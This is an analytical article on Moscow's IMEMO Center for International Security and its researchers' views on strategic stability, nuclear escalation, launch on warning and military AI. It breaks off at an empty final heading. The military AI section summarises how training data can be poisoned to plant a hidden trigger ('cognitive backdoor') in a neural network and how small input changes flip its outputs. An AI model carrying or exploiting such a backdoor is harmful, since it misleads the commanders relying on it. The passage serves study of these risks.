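# IMEMO and its Center for International Security on military AI and strategic stability

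## The institute, its Center for International Security and the idea of strategic stability

The Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO, from its Russian initials) is a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. Its Center for International Security (the Center) studies nuclear weapons, arms control and new military technology. In recent years its researchers have also written about artificial intelligence in armed forces and how it could affect the nuclear balance between Russia and the United States. They judge these effects in terms of strategic stability, a concept from Cold War arms control. In its narrow sense, strategic stability means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first.

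### An adviser to governments

IMEMO opened in 1956. According to Math-Net.Ru's *Institute of World Economy and International Relations RAS, Russia*, it succeeded the Institute of World Economy and Politics, which existed from 1925 to 1948 under the academician E. S. Varga. IMEMO is now named after Yevgeny Primakov, who directed it from 1985 to 1989 and later became Russia's prime minister.

Soviet leaders turned to the institute for advice. According to Cherkasov (2004), *«Золотой век» в формате застоя* ("A 'golden age' in the format of stagnation"), a chapter of a history of IMEMO, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers could change the institute's research plans and give it many tasks outside them. The institute sent officials closed forecasts and memos, some of them unrequested. In 1972 it sent them a four-volume forecast of the capitalist economies up to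 1990, predicting that technical progress in the West would speed up, contrary to the official doctrine that capitalism was decaying. Its director at the time, Nikolai Inozemtsev, presented the main points at meetings with Leonid Brezhnev. IMEMO's specialists also studied strategic arms limitation. Primakov, deputy director from 1970, introduced "situation analysis", a simulation in which experts work through a particular international situation and forecast how it will develop. The Foreign Ministry and the foreign intelligence service later adopted the method.

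It is doubtful that any of this influenced policy much. Oleg Bykov, a former deputy director, told Cherkasov that Soviet policymakers attached no importance to critical analysis, even from authoritative sources. He also recalled that closed forecasts could be franker than published work because they did not also have to serve as propaganda.

The clearest case of IMEMO expertise entering arms control is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the Soviet Union and the United States signed in 1991. Alexei Arbatov, who now heads the Center, was then a department head at IMEMO. In an interview with Anufriev (2024), *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, he recalled advising the Soviet delegation in Geneva and working on the Soviet–US joint statement of June 1990. IMEMO's publications use the definition of strategic stability from that statement. Because Arbatov helped prepare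 the text, he can explain it with first-hand knowledge, but he also has a stake in how it is interpreted.

### The Center and its authors

Biographies of Arbatov differ on when he became head of the Center. *Arbatov, Alexey G*, a profile by PIR Center, a Moscow organisation specialising in nuclear non-proliferation, lists him as its head since 1994. Luxembourg Forum's *Arbatov Alexey* lists him as head of an IMEMO department until 1994 and mentions the Center only under 1997. By either account, he led it for years while serving in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, where he represented the liberal party Yabloko until 2003 and was deputy chairman of the Defence Committee. There he initiated a 1999 law on financing Russia's strategic nuclear forces.

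The contributor list in *Strategic Review 2025* (Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent guide to the Center's structure. It shows two departments, one for disarmament and conflict resolution and one for military and economic security, and two sections that belong to neither department.

| Researcher | Post | Recent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantin Bogdanov | Head, Section for Strategic Analysis and Forecasting | Strategic stability; negotiations over Ukraine |
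| Alexander Yermakov | Junior researcher in Bogdanov's section | The US "Golden Dome" missile defence project |
| Sergey Oznobishchev | Head, Section of Military-Political Analysis and Research Projects | European security |
| Natalia Romashkina | Senior researcher, Department for Disarmament and Conflict Resolution Studies | Military AI; information security |
| Alexander Savelyev | Chief research fellow, IMEMO (2023) | Nuclear deterrence; missile defence |
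| Dmitry Stefanovich | Researcher, Section for Military Economy and Innovations | Military AI; strategic stability |
| Andrei Zagorski | Head, Department for Disarmament and Conflict Resolution Studies | European security; arms control |

In March 2026 IMEMO's *Group of Information Security Problems* page listed Romashkina as head of that group. This may well be compatible with her other post, since Zagorski also holds more than one. IMEMO's *Andrei Zagorski* page lists him as head of both the department, since 2011, and its section on non-proliferation and arms limitation. IMEMO's *Section for Non-Proliferation and Arms Limitation* page for 2026 also lists Dmitri Trenin, a well-known foreign policy analyst who used to write for the Carnegie Endowment. Savelyev signed his 2023 article as a fellow of IMEMO, without mentioning the Center.

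IMEMO publishes the monthly journal *World Economy and International Relations* (MEMO), the journal *Pathways to Peace and Security* and an annual forecast, *Russia and the World*. Arbatov edits a newer annual, the *Strategic Review*, which IMEMO produces jointly with MGIMO, the university of the Russian Foreign Ministry. The third issue, on 2025, is in Russian and English, had a print run of 300 copies, and includes a chapter on military AI by Romashkina and Stefanovich.

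IMEMO has close ties to the state. It is legally a federal budget-funded institution, according to the affiliation line in Bogdanov (2022), *Стратегическая стабильность* ("Strategic stability"). MGIMO's development programme supported the *Strategic Review*, and Zagorski and Oznobishchev are professors at MGIMO. Arbatov is a member of the Foreign Ministry's research council, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Alexey Arbatov*.

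These ties show most in writing about the war in Ukraine and about blame. In the preface to the *Strategic Review*, Bogdanov and colleagues call the war "the Ukrainian crisis" and say Russia decided in August 2025 to end its moratorium on medium-range missiles because "Moscow's patience ran out". Yet the same preface warns that some people in Russia, as well as in the United States, want to abandon the treaty banning nuclear tests. Arbatov has been more critical. Arbatov (2023), *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability*, faults Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, for ignoring two principles that Moscow accepted in 1990. The memo counts 28 years since the joint statement, which dates its writing to 2018. In 2024, during the war, he spoke to Anufriev with evident distaste about "militant patriots" who openly call for the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

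Despite the institute's position, its authors do more than repeat official lines, and their articles are not statements of Russian policy. Their criticism of Russian weapons deserves particular attention, because a state-funded author takes some risk in making it. When they blame a failure on Washington alone, readers have more reason to look for outside confirmation.

### First strike, retaliation and warning

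In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. First use is broader and covers any case in which one side is the first to use a nuclear weapon, including a single small one on a battlefield. Retaliation is the victim's counterattack with the weapons that survive. If enough of them are certain to survive, an attacker can expect to be devastated in return and gains nothing by striking first.

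The incentive to strike first depends heavily on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose that two countries have equal numbers of missiles in underground silos, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles for every one it destroys, so firing its entire force would still leave half of the other side's missiles intact. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five, and the attacker can eliminate all the other side's silos with a fifth of its own force. In general, if each missile carries *m* warheads and the attacker aims *k* warheads at each silo, it destroys up to *m*/*k* missiles for each one it fires. Whenever that ratio is above one, striking first gives the attacker an advantage in purely military terms, even if the two sides start with equal forces.

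This is roughly what happened in the 1970s and 1980s. Arbatov told Anufriev that each side came to have many more warheads than the other had missiles and bombers, so equal totals no longer removed the fear of a disarming attack. Missiles in fixed silos were the most exposed. Submarines at sea and road-mobile launchers are much harder to find, and by Arbatov's figures they now carry up to 70 per cent of both countries' strategic warheads.

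A country can also try to save its silo missiles by launching them when it detects an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This is called launch on warning. It relies on an early warning system, the satellites and radars that detect incoming missiles, and on nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a leadership directs its nuclear forces. In Arbatov's account, Russia plans for a mixture of launch on warning and later retaliation. Some enemy warheads would probably arrive before all the silo missiles had left, because of geography and flight times, and submarines and mobile launchers would fire afterwards. Launch on warning leaves leaders a few minutes to decide, and Arbatov pointed out that warning systems sometimes give false alarms and can themselves be attacked.

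### What strategic stability means

Arbatov and Dvorkin (2011) write in *Strategic Stability before and after Cold War* that Moscow and Washington had long used the term "strategic stability" in different senses, and agreed on a definition, in the most general form, only in their joint statement of June 1990. Arbatov and Dvorkin believe this definition replaced an older principle, "equality and equal security", which they consider too vague to have bound anyone.

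The text (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) is a plan for talks to follow START I. The two governments aimed to ensure "strategic stability, transparency and predictability" through agreements that improve the survivability of forces, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and settle an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. They also promised to put fewer warheads on each missile or bomber and to give priority to systems likely to survive an attack. The arithmetic above explains both promises. A missile with fewer warheads can destroy fewer targets, and mobile or submerged launchers give an attacker no fixed target. The plan covers defences because a country that could shoot down a weakened retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

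Viktor Koltunov, a retired major general who was deputy chief of the General Staff's treaty department, argues that the statement contains no definition and that nobody was trying to write one. When Anufriev put this to him, Arbatov conceded that the text is convoluted, a compromise between the two states and probably between factions inside each, but said that it contains an indirect and "somewhat masked" definition. Koltunov has the better case on the wording, because the statement presents removing incentives for a first strike as one of several means to stability. Arbatov's reading is a reasonable reconstruction, because the other measures all serve to remove those incentives. His reading is also common; Trenin (2019), for example, attributes the same definition to the two governments in *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*.

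Arbatov cites the sevenfold fall in the two countries' strategic warheads over the thirty years after START I as proof that the concept worked. But the Cold War ended and the Soviet economy collapsed in the same years, so the fall cannot show how much the definition contributed. He is less satisfied with the part about defences, since the United States left the treaty limiting missile defence in 2002. In his memo, he also proposes broadening the definition to include removing incentives for "a first use of nuclear weapons", as well as for a first strike. He was thinking of plans for limited nuclear strikes in a regional conflict, which the 1990 formula does not cover and which he regards as inherently escalatory.

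Russia's Defence Ministry uses the term much more loosely. In *Стабильная стратегичность* ("Stable strategicness"), an essay of personal views, Stefanovich (2026) notes that the ministry's leaders sometimes count international terrorism and confrontation in the information sphere among the factors of strategic stability. He finds the narrow definitions the most elegant. A 2023 US report on the country's strategic posture also uses the term broadly, to include political relations as well as the military balance, and Beijing has offered Washington "constructive strategic stability" as a basis for their whole relationship.

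Under the narrow definition, one can ask whether any weapon or computer system makes a first strike more attractive or increases the other side's fear of one, and an opponent can check the answer. The ministry's definition makes almost any hostile act by a rival destabilising, and it is hard to see what evidence could show otherwise. The negotiators of 1990 addressed wider dangers separately, in another paragraph of the statement, where they undertook to reduce the chance of nuclear war arising from "accident, miscalculation, terrorism, or unexpected technological breakthrough".

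The sharpest criticism of the narrow concept comes from within IMEMO. Savelyev (2023), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense*, accepts the classical meaning and divides it into crisis stability, meaning weak incentives to strike first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, meaning weak incentives to build more weapons. But he limits the concept to Russia and the United States, because it presupposes two roughly equal powers that each admit the other is a potential enemy. Neither Moscow nor Beijing could make that admission about the other. The concept also leaves out non-strategic nuclear weapons, the category that currently worries Arbatov most.

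Savelyev then rejects the scenario that analysts use to test stability, in which they imagine a massive surprise attack and count what survives. He considers it "absolutely far-fetched" because an attacker's preparations would be visible, especially in a crisis, and the intended victim would send its submarines to sea and disperse its bombers. No missile defence is perfect, and a single warhead of several hundred kilotons on the attacker's capital would be a catastrophe. He concludes that missile defence does not deserve its reputation as destabilising. Arbatov agrees that Russian missiles can overcome any American defence in the foreseeable future, though he still prefers negotiated limits.

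A test of this kind can be useful even if nobody expects the event, just as engineers design a bridge for loads it will probably never carry. Savelyev is persuasive on the deliberate surprise attack, but he adds the condition that leaders on both sides are reasonable and will not knowingly choose suicide. A reasonable leader might still fire after wrongly concluding that enemy missiles were already on their way. The certainty of retaliation and the visibility of an attacker's preparations offer little protection against that mistake.

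## How non-nuclear weapons and automated warning could start a nuclear war

In *Entanglement as a New Security Threat* (2017), Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov argue that a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone planning it, partly through mistakes of this kind. The paper is the Russian chapter of a volume that James Acton edited for Carnegie. Dvorkin, a retired major general, was a chief researcher at the Center. Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces. Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017), a summary of the volume, lists its forms: missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases and support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons or their command systems.

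Part of the chapter criticizes Russian strategists. The authors believe these strategists assume that any decision to use nuclear weapons would be rational, and conclude that no great power would start a war certain to devastate it. The authors reply that wars can grow out of a chain of military moves that each side considers defensive. They attribute the world's survival of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to "sheer luck".

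### From a conventional war to a nuclear one

Suppose that Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Eastern Europe or the Arctic, and NATO attacks Russian airfields and naval bases. Russia keeps its strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as its ordinary ships and aircraft, for economic and administrative reasons, so these attacks could destroy nuclear forces by accident. In the air, some Russian bombers might be flying conventional missions while others patrolled with nuclear weapons to avoid being destroyed on the ground, and NATO fighters could shoot down either kind.

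The fighting could also spread to space. Precision weapons depend on satellites for reconnaissance, navigation and communications, so both sides would probably treat these satellites as legitimate targets. Some communications satellites also carry orders to nuclear submarines and bombers. They share high orbits with the satellites that watch for missile launches, and the authors see a "very high probability" that attacks on the communications satellites would destroy a few of the warning satellites.

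Moscow might interpret the loss of its warning satellites as the start of a disarming strike and begin the launch sequence for its silo missiles. The authors believe that, under standard procedures, it would probably still wait to launch until ground radars confirmed the attack or the enemy destroyed them. Conventional attacks on the radars would be especially dangerous because they would remove this safeguard and could look like confirmation of the strike.

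The chapter says Russia might then deliberately launch a limited nuclear strike, either in response to attacks on its nuclear forces or before such attacks, against the airfields and naval bases from which it expected them. Moscow would be counting on a limited American reply, but the authors think the reply might be massive. They quote Sergei Sukhanov, general designer at Vympel, which designs strategic defence systems. He argued that Russia could not shoot down every attacking aircraft and missile, and should rely on "an operation of nuclear deterrence" to make the enemy stop.

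The satellite step was the most speculative. The chapter says that neither country was deploying dedicated anti-satellite weapons, and that existing air and missile defences did not appear able to reach the high orbits. Arbatov (2020), in *Вооружения и дипломатия* ("Armaments and diplomacy"), says the same of the anti-satellite systems the great powers had tested. Bases and radars, however, were already within reach of ordinary cruise missiles.

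### The feared disarming strike

Russian officials have long warned of an attack with conventional precision weapons that would destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces. Vladimir Putin said in 2015 that a strategy for such a strike already existed. Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, estimated that it could destroy 90 per cent of Russia's strategic forces within several hours.

The three authors do not believe it. They cite calculations by Russian military specialists for an attack on missile silos with subsonic cruise missiles. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying one silo, an attacker would need 14 missiles accurate to 5 metres, or 35 accurate to 8 metres. If each missile's chance of success is independent of the others, these figures imply that a single missile would destroy the silo about 19 per cent of the time at 5-metre accuracy and 8 per cent at 8-metre accuracy.

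At the lower accuracy, destroying the roughly 90 silos at Tatishchevo alone would require 3,150 missiles. That is half of the 6,300 Tomahawk cruise missiles that, according to unconfirmed reports, the United States could deploy by 2020. Many other silo fields were out of range of sea-launched missiles. The attacking missiles would take two hours or more to arrive and would not all land at once, so Russia could fire during the attack. In his 2020 article, Arbatov adds that the United States would need several months to move its aircraft and ships into position and could not hide these movements.

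Russia's mobile missiles would also be hard to find. Arbatov points out that a reconnaissance satellite in low orbit takes more than ten hours to return to the same area. With the usual three or four satellites, the United States could not locate all 170 Russian mobile missiles at once.

The chapter suggests that the fear persisted because Russia's armed forces and arms industry, which had lost their main rival after the Cold War, found a new contest with the United States and a reason for large budgets in "air-space war". Air-space defence accounted for about a fifth of the armaments programme that Russia announced in 2011. Yet the theorists of air-space war never said whether they meant a nuclear war or a conventional one.

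The authors still think Moscow's fear of a disarming strike could cause escalation. The less confident Moscow is that its forces would survive, the sooner it might use them. Cruise missiles could not disarm Russia, but they could destroy radars, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, which might be enough to provoke a nuclear response.

### Minutes to decide

An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2015) puts the flight time of strategic missiles at 15 to 30 minutes. Satellites can detect a launch within the first few minutes. *Stabilizing Decisions* (Dvorkin, 2015) explains that Russia's satellites could show where missiles had come from and how large the attack might be, but not where the missiles were going. Leaders decide whether to launch only after radars on the country's borders supply that information.

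The American physicist Theodore Postol drew up a timeline for the later stages after Ukraine attacked Russian warning radars in 2024. The Los Alamos Study Group (2024) published it:

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Attacking missiles rise into the radars' line of sight | 1 |
| Radars track them and estimate the attack's size and direction | 1 |
| Political and military leaders confer | 1–3 |
| Commanders send the launch order and missile units authenticate it | 2–4 |
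| Crews carry out the launch procedure | 1–3 |
| The launched missiles get clear of their silos | 1 |
| Total | 7–13 |

According to the Carnegie chapter, radars can confirm a ballistic missile's path 10 to 15 minutes before impact. The three stages after the leaders' conference take 4 to 8 minutes, so the leaders have 2 to 11 minutes to decide. In Sputnik's *How Long It Would Take Russia to Respond to Potential Nuclear Attack* (2019), a Russian commander said that leaders would have "tens of minutes". That is hard to reconcile with these times unless Russia is prepared to wait until after the first warheads land.

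A false alarm can enter at either of the first two steps, through a satellite or a radar. In 1983 a Soviet satellite falsely reported a missile attack, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it an error. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) lists human mistakes, technical faults and natural events as possible causes of failure. Radars provide a check on the satellites, but hypersonic gliders would largely remove it. After a rocket launches them, gliders fly through the upper atmosphere, too low for warning radars to detect until three or four minutes before impact. By Postol's figures, that is too late to launch anything. Russia would have to act on satellite data alone, which the Carnegie paper describes as probably the greatest danger that gliders create.

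Much depends on what Russia means by its main option, which it calls *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*. Arbatov told Anufriev that this is launch under attack rather than pure launch on warning, because some enemy warheads would land before all the silo missiles had left. Anufriev raised a different account, which the researcher Pavel Podvig had got from Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet military-industrial complex. Khromov said the Soviet Union would use warning only to get ready, and would not launch until some enemy warheads had reached its territory.

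If leaders must wait for explosions, a faulty satellite cannot start a war by itself, which is a serious objection to the whole argument about false alarms. But Putin's description in 2018 suggests a different rule. *Nuclear Deterrence* (Arbatov 2019) quotes him as saying that the system detects a launch, tracks the missile and identifies where it will land, and that Russia strikes back once it knows "for certain" that it is under attack. He did not mention waiting for an explosion. Outsiders cannot tell which rule applies today. If it is Khromov's, false alarms are much less dangerous than Arbatov and Dvorkin believe, though the danger from conventional attacks on nuclear forces remains.

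### Automation and Perimeter

Dvorkin's concern about automation is that the computers that process warning data could make an error. He thinks decades of work have minimized this risk but not eliminated it. According to the Carnegie chapter, the command systems themselves were isolated and well protected against hacking, but the radio links to warning satellites were more vulnerable, and an attacker could use them to create a false alarm. Two years later, Arbatov wrote more broadly that cyber weapons could probably disable warning systems or trigger false alarms.

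The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed or cut off its leaders. RAND, an American research organisation, describes Perimeter as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership. One of RAND's three scenarios for an accidental Russian or American launch is a false indication of attack from Perimeter. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says more generally that the design of Russia's command system rules out accidental or unauthorised launch orders. That design does not protect against a valid order from leaders who have received false information.

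### Missile defence

Missile defences can also complicate a crisis. Dvorkin wrote in 2015 that Russia had no tested, working system against intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles. The system around Moscow had been designed to use nuclear-armed interceptors, which Russia was replacing with non-nuclear ones. He approved of the change because a single conventional missile fired at the Moscow region could otherwise have triggered nuclear explosions over it.

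The Carnegie chapter describes a Russian worry that American defences too weak to stop a massive attack could still stop a limited one, which is the kind Russian planners have in mind as an answer to conventional attack. To get a limited strike through, Russia might need to blind the defences by attacking warning satellites and radars, and Washington would then see the strike as much less limited. The chapter treats this worry as more plausible than the crude fear that a conventional strike could destroy 90 per cent of Russia's strategic missiles and American interceptors could stop the remaining 50 or 60.

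Donald Trump's "Golden Dome", a planned global missile defence with many interceptors in orbit, could make this problem worse. According to Bogdanov and colleagues' summary of Alexander Yermakov's chapter on the project, it is likely to slow down and shrink because of cost and technical difficulties, as Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" did in the 1980s, but for the next few years it will strongly influence what weapons Russia and China build. In a 2020 article, Arbatov doubted space-based interceptors partly because they would have to fly in low orbits, where anti-satellite weapons could reach them. If the United States deployed them anyway, an opponent would have another reason to start a war by attacking satellites.

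### How plans can trap leaders

In a 2019 essay, Arbatov asks why countries keep such risky options. He argues that engineers and officers design weapons to destroy particular targets under particular conditions, not for "deterrence" in general, and that their plans later limit what a political leader can do in a crisis. Russia's heaviest missiles, for example, sit in silos, so planners who want to be sure of using them must rely on launch on warning. Arbatov infers that the planners do not consider later retaliation by submarines and mobile missiles destructive enough.

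He finds this unnecessary. In the models he cites, neither side could destroy more than half of the other's strategic forces in a first strike, and the attacker would use 20 per cent more weapons than it destroyed. He concludes that deterrence keeps the peace only when combined with arms control, and that without arms control it feeds an arms race and makes crises more dangerous.

Medium-range missiles worry him most in this respect, because their flight times could be too short for launch on warning. He quotes the retired general Viktor Esin as saying that American deployments in Europe would force Russia to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes. By 2025, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, Russia was preparing to station its new medium-range Oreshnik missile in Belarus.

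### Would leaders really make this mistake?

Dvorkin concedes to the sceptics that no sensible head of state would order an immediate launch because of one missile, or even several. But he does not trust leaders to stay sensible when the two countries are already in a crisis, a warning suggests a massive attack, and they have only minutes to decide. The Carnegie chapter also counters the sceptics, because the limited strike it describes does not depend on anyone mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one.

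The war in Ukraine has tested parts of the argument. Ukraine attacked Russian warning radars in 2024 and bases of Russia's long-range bombers in June 2025. In November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik without a nuclear warhead at a Ukrainian missile factory. None of these attacks led to the use of nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that such attacks almost automatically cause escalation. But the test is incomplete because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to see its attacks as preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Moscow would have much more reason to suspect such preparation in the war the chapter describes, which is with the United States and NATO.

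Arbatov has sounded calmer about the risk of a strategic nuclear strike. In 2019 he wrote that nuclear war was much more likely than in the late 1980s. In 2024 he told Anufriev that nobody was worried about a strategic nuclear strike, despite the war, and he credited past arms treaties for this. He thought a scare like the one in 1983 could happen again, though not at the level of strategic forces.

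### What the authors would change

The 2017 chapter proposes counting intercontinental gliders, whatever warheads they carry, under the successor to New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic weapons. It also proposes banning shorter-range land-based gliders by extending the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and Russia would notify each other before moving unusual numbers of ships, submarines or aircraft within range of strategic targets, and would limit tests of dedicated anti-satellite weapons. The United States has since left the 1987 treaty, in 2019, and New START's extension was due to end in February 2026.

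Dvorkin proposed that the Russian and American presidents jointly give up launch on warning, and stop practising it, without a treaty. Both countries could still retaliate with submarines and other forces likely to survive an attack. Arbatov also favours giving it up, if both sides first agree to limit the weapons that threaten each other's forces and command systems. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford 2010) surveys earlier criticism of launch on warning and a response that emphasises deterrence. An enemy that expects Russia to wait, for instance, can be more confident of destroying its silos. Dvorkin admits that neither side could initially verify the other's promise, and it would be hardest to trust in a crisis, when it would matter most. He suggests adding checks later by gradually lowering the readiness of the missiles.

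## What IMEMO's authors say military AI changes

Much of the danger that Arbatov and Dvorkin describe depends on whether leaders can tell a real attack from a false alarm, and whether enough of their weapons would survive if they waited to find out. Other IMEMO researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect both. Pavel Karasev, a senior researcher at the institute, made this argument in a chapter of IMEMO's *Russia* (2020), a supplement to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Natalia Romashkina and Dmitry Stefanovich of the Center have since developed it.

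### Networks that are hard to check

Karasev starts with deep neural networks, which pass data, such as a radar image, through several layers of calculations to produce an answer, such as "object" or "no object". Specialists train a network on examples labelled with the correct answer. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

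No set of training examples can cover every situation a network may face in war, and bad examples make its answers worse. An enemy who tampers with the examples can also plant a hidden trigger, which Karasev calls a "cognitive backdoor". The network then works normally until a particular pattern of data makes it respond abnormally. Even without a backdoor, a tiny change to a picture can completely change the network's answer. Karasev therefore expects attacks in which hackers break into a system and then feed the network specially prepared data. He argues that existing cybersecurity methods will not be enough against such attacks.

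Karasev's companion article, *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), explains why older military systems were harder to attack. Designers built them for a single purpose and usually kept them off public networks, and their outdated components contained few hidden functions that an outsider could exploit. Modernisation is removing this protection. Russia's missile forces, for instance, planned to finish switching to digital communications by 2020.

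Even the operators of a neural network often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Karasev concludes that nobody can verify whether a network has learned a restriction, such as the rule against attacking civilians. This is also a problem for arms control, because inspectors can count missiles but could not confirm a promise about how a network will behave. In their introduction to the *Strategic Review*, Bogdanov and colleagues consider it obvious that traditional arms control methods cannot control AI.

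Some of Karasev's technical judgements are now out of date. He distinguished "weak" AI, which performs strictly defined tasks, from "strong" AI, a computer equivalent of the human brain, and quoted the academician Igor Kalyaev's opinion that strong AI was unlikely on conventional computers. He wrote that all AI in practical use was weak, could not set its own goals and had no safeguards for recognising its mistakes. General-purpose models on conventional chips now carry out long tasks on their own, including writing and testing software, and often find their own errors. Whether they count as "strong" depends partly on the definition, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that people keep redefining AI as whatever computers cannot yet do. Karasev's warnings about bad data, hidden triggers and opacity are less dated, because they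 apply to general-purpose models as well as narrow ones.

### From weapons to nuclear command

Karasev borrows a classification of autonomous weapons from the US Defense Department. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human action once activated. Greater autonomy removes some errors that people make because they are slow, tired or under stress, but adds errors in how the machine collects and interprets data. Deciding who is responsible for an unlawful attack also becomes harder, and terrorists or rebels might seize control of the weapon.

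Karasev doubts that keeping a human in the decision chain would be enough. In 2010 Philip Alston, a UN special rapporteur, warned that drone operators working at screens thousands of miles from the battlefield could develop a "Playstation" mentality towards killing. Those operators at least see what is happening, but Karasev expects that future operators might only give the order to attack and never see the victims.

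He is more tentative about nuclear forces. As of 2020, no country had shown that AI made its nuclear command systems more effective, so he calls any assessment hypothetical. He expects the main benefit to be saved time. Russian leaders would have roughly 2 to 11 minutes to decide on a launch, by the estimates above, and software that combined satellite and radar data faster could give them a clearer picture in that time. He links this benefit to launch on warning, since a country with that policy could be less likely to fire by mistake. A country that planned to wait for explosions before firing would presumably gain less.

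The same ability to sift large amounts of data could help an attacker find weapons that were once safe because nobody could locate them. Karasev's example is a fleet of autonomous sea drones that detects nuclear submarines. If AI improves the missile defences of the country under attack, more of its weapons survive to retaliate, but better defences on the attacker's side would stop more of the retaliating warheads. Karasev's gravest warning is that a technical error could start a nuclear war if a command system, such as a "dead hand", has too much autonomy.

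### An illustration

A hypothetical arsenal illustrates how better tracking could affect retaliation. Suppose a country has *N* warheads, a share *s* of them survives a first strike, and the attacker's defences stop a share *d* of the survivors. Then *N* × *s* × (1 − *d*) warheads arrive in retaliation. With 1,000 warheads, 30 per cent survival and defences that stop 10 per cent, 270 arrive.

| Case | Survive | Stopped | Arrive |
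|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| AI-aided tracking halves survival | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| The same, but the defences can still stop 30 warheads | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| AI helps the victim hide, and survival rises to 40 per cent | 400 | 40 | 360 |

The third case may be more realistic than the second. A missile defence has a fixed number of interceptors, so it stops a larger share of a smaller retaliation. Tracking and missile defence therefore reinforce each other.

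Even 120 warheads would devastate any country. Savelyev's objection that one large warhead on the attacker's capital would already be a catastrophe applies here, so the change from 270 to 135 would hardly persuade a sensible leader to strike first. The more realistic danger is that a government that expects only half as many of its warheads as before to survive a first strike has a stronger reason to rely on launch on warning, which makes a false alarm more likely to end in a real launch. Better tracking by one country could therefore cancel out the benefit of better warning in the other.

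### AI in weapons and AI that advises people

In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) divides military AI into onboard systems, which guide weapons, and decision-support systems, which process information or suggest options to a human who decides. The two can overlap, especially in drone swarms.

Stefanovich had already applied this distinction to Russian nuclear forces in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. He writes that hypersonic gliders such as Russia's Avangard need onboard guidance because they are extremely difficult to control from outside during flight. AI could also make decoys more convincing and a warhead's path harder to predict. It could steer the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, though he warns that such drones would be dangerous if they got out of control or ran into an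 adversary's.

Decision-support systems would do a much wider range of work. In an attack, they could estimate its size, source and purpose, help move forces out of danger and plan the retaliation. In peacetime, they could manage supplies and maintenance. The research Stefanovich cites is modest. In 2015 Russian specialists proposed an automated supply system for units with mobile missiles. In 2018 others presented a neural network that predicts how much longer a missile system's components will last, which they had tested on air-conditioning equipment. He writes that elements of AI already support decisions about Russia's strategic forces, but these two projects do not show the extent of that support.

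His main worry about decision support is that officers might form their view of a situation entirely from a machine's conclusions. A human would still make the decision, but would have nothing independent to check it against. An enemy who corrupted the data at the start could then mislead the whole chain of command. Horowitz makes a similar point about Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983, arguing that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the computer over his own judgement.

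In their chapter on military AI in the *Strategic Review*, Romashkina and Stefanovich discuss Israel's use of an AI system called "The Gospel" in Gaza. They report estimates that the system identifies 3,000 to 15,000 targets a month, or 100 to 500 a day, which a commander on duty then reviews. An officer working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target at the low estimate and less than 3 minutes at the high one. The wide range shows how uncertain the estimates are, but the authors have good reason to doubt that people can properly assess so many targets. They are less convincing when they use the total death toll in Gaza as evidence against Israel's claims of accuracy, because they accept that the attacks did not rely on this system alone.

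### Why no technology is stabilizing in itself

In his 2025 article, Stefanovich argues that no new technology is strictly stabilizing or destabilizing, because its effect depends on how a country uses it and how an opponent sees it and responds. His example is American missile defence, which led Russia to develop new ways of delivering nuclear weapons. Washington then cited those weapons to justify developing its own arsenal.

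Onboard AI could set off the same kind of exchange. In his article for the Council, Stefanovich suggests that AI will strengthen strategic stability by making nuclear weapons more accurate and more likely to survive and get past defences. He bases this on the Russian Foreign Ministry's view that stability rests on assured retaliation. Survival clearly helps with retaliation, but retaliating against cities does not require great accuracy, whereas attacking missile silos does, as the earlier figures for cruise missiles show. An American planner could therefore see AI guidance as preparation for a first strike.

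Stefanovich does not always apply his principle evenly. He says Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far had more of a stabilizing effect, but warns that future developments, including a larger American hypersonic arsenal, could be destabilizing. By his own argument, the effect of the Russian weapons also depends on how Washington sees them.

### The picture in 2026

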